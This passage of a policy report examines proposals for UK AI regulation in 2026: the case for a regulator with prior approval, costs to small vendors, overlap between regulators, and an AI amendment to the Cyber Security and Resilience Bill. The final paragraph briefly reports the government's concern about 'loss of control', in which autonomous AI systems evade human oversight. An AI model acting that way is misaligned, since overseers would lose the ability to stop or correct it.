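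Those delays happened in a country without an AI regulator, so an AI regulator cannot have caused them, although other laws may have. The four-point difference from the EU is better evidence for the objection, but it doesn't separate the effect of the AI Act from that of the EU's other rules. The figures also concern general-purpose models. A benefits office that waits three months for a fraud tool isn't competing with hackers, though the wait does harm if the old method misses more fraud or wrongly accuses more people.

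In a Lords debate on 4 June (Parallel Parliament, 2026), one speaker acknowledged that the UK fears impeding growth and points to Europe, where regulation has damaged innovation. The speaker still held that regulation and growth are compatible. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee goes further and argues that growth depends on trust. It cites OECD estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to UK output, but expects organisations to hold back if they don't trust the technology. That seems plausible for a benefits office, which may hesitate to buy a tool after another office's tool has wrongly stopped thousands of payments. Neither argument shows that prior approval in particular would create that trust.

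Small vendors have a stronger complaint, because a company that sells a £50,000 tool could hardly pay for six weeks of work by five assessors. The regulator could base its fees on turnover. It could also approve the product once for all the vendor's customers, with a shorter check at each office. A single approval would save money for the vendor and for later customers, which would not have to commission their own code reviews.

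A new regulator also risks duplicating the work of existing ones. A company that sells AI to hospitals might need both a medical device certificate and the AI regulator's approval. The seller of a hiring tool could have to meet different definitions of meaningful review from the ICO and the new body. The Act could prevent much of this if it recognised existing approvals where the approver has properly tested human oversight.

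The present arrangement also duplicates effort, because at least 13 regulators need people who can read code and design a planted-error test. A central team could do that work for all of them and lend staff to the ICO for a benefits audit or to Ofcom for a moderation audit. It would cost far less than a regulator with its own approval regime. But without new legal powers, the team could examine only what the borrowing regulator was already entitled to see.

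### The government's position in December 2026

Labour came to power with a narrower plan than either committee's. In the King's Speech of July 2024, the government promised to place requirements on companies developing the most powerful AI models. That November Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that legislation would make developers' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn what is now AISI into an arm's-length body. The government never introduced the bill. In February 2026 Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that he saw no reason to change AISI's design, because its access to models was unmatched, but that he would keep the question under review. The White House's request to hold back models from AISI came seven months later.

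Ministers have since become more willing to talk about legislation. Narayan wrote in September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In a Cabinet Office press release of 12 October, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), he promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) reported that the government was struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover.

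The Joint Committee on Human Rights gave the government two months to respond, and that deadline passed on 14 November. On the same timetable, a response to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee would be due in January 2027. The October announcements did not commit ministers to a general AI regulator or to prior approval.

In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament, Narayan (2026) said that reducing risk may increasingly depend on independently checking important claims about how AI systems are developed and operate. The government will explore how British hardware expertise can help. Hardware might one day stop a vendor from showing an auditor one version of the fraud tool and supplying another, by proving which version was running on a given day, but it could not prove that a caseworker had read the file.

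The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services such as health, energy and drinking water, is the only current legislation that might give the government powers over AI developers. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the government tabled an AI amendment on 19 October. The amendment's stated purpose is to help the government find out how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Further regulations and a consultation with industry would follow.

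Smith reads the amendment much more broadly. She writes that it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, require developers to test their models and impose sanctions on those that refuse. The Bill could cover an AI developer as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model. Smith opposes the clause and wanted Parliament to have more time to examine it. Her account and the government's could both be accurate, because a clause written for cyber incidents can still give officials broad powers.

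The Commons considered the Lords' amendments to the Bill on 24 November, and the Bill was still progressing through Parliament four days later, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) says the committee will assess the proposed protections against evidence from AI companies and their former employees.

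Even on Smith's reading, the clause would do little for benefits claimants. Ministers have not named welfare offices among the essential services, and the vendor of a fraud tool is unlikely to count as a critical supplier. The clause could matter more to a hospital that used an AI agent to manage its drug orders. The Cabinet Office says the government wants to strengthen protection against "loss of control", in which autonomous AI systems evade human oversight. If the final regulations covered that risk, officials might be able to test whether the hospital's staff could stop the agent. But a cyber security law may not let anyone test whether a pharmacist would notice a wrong order in time.
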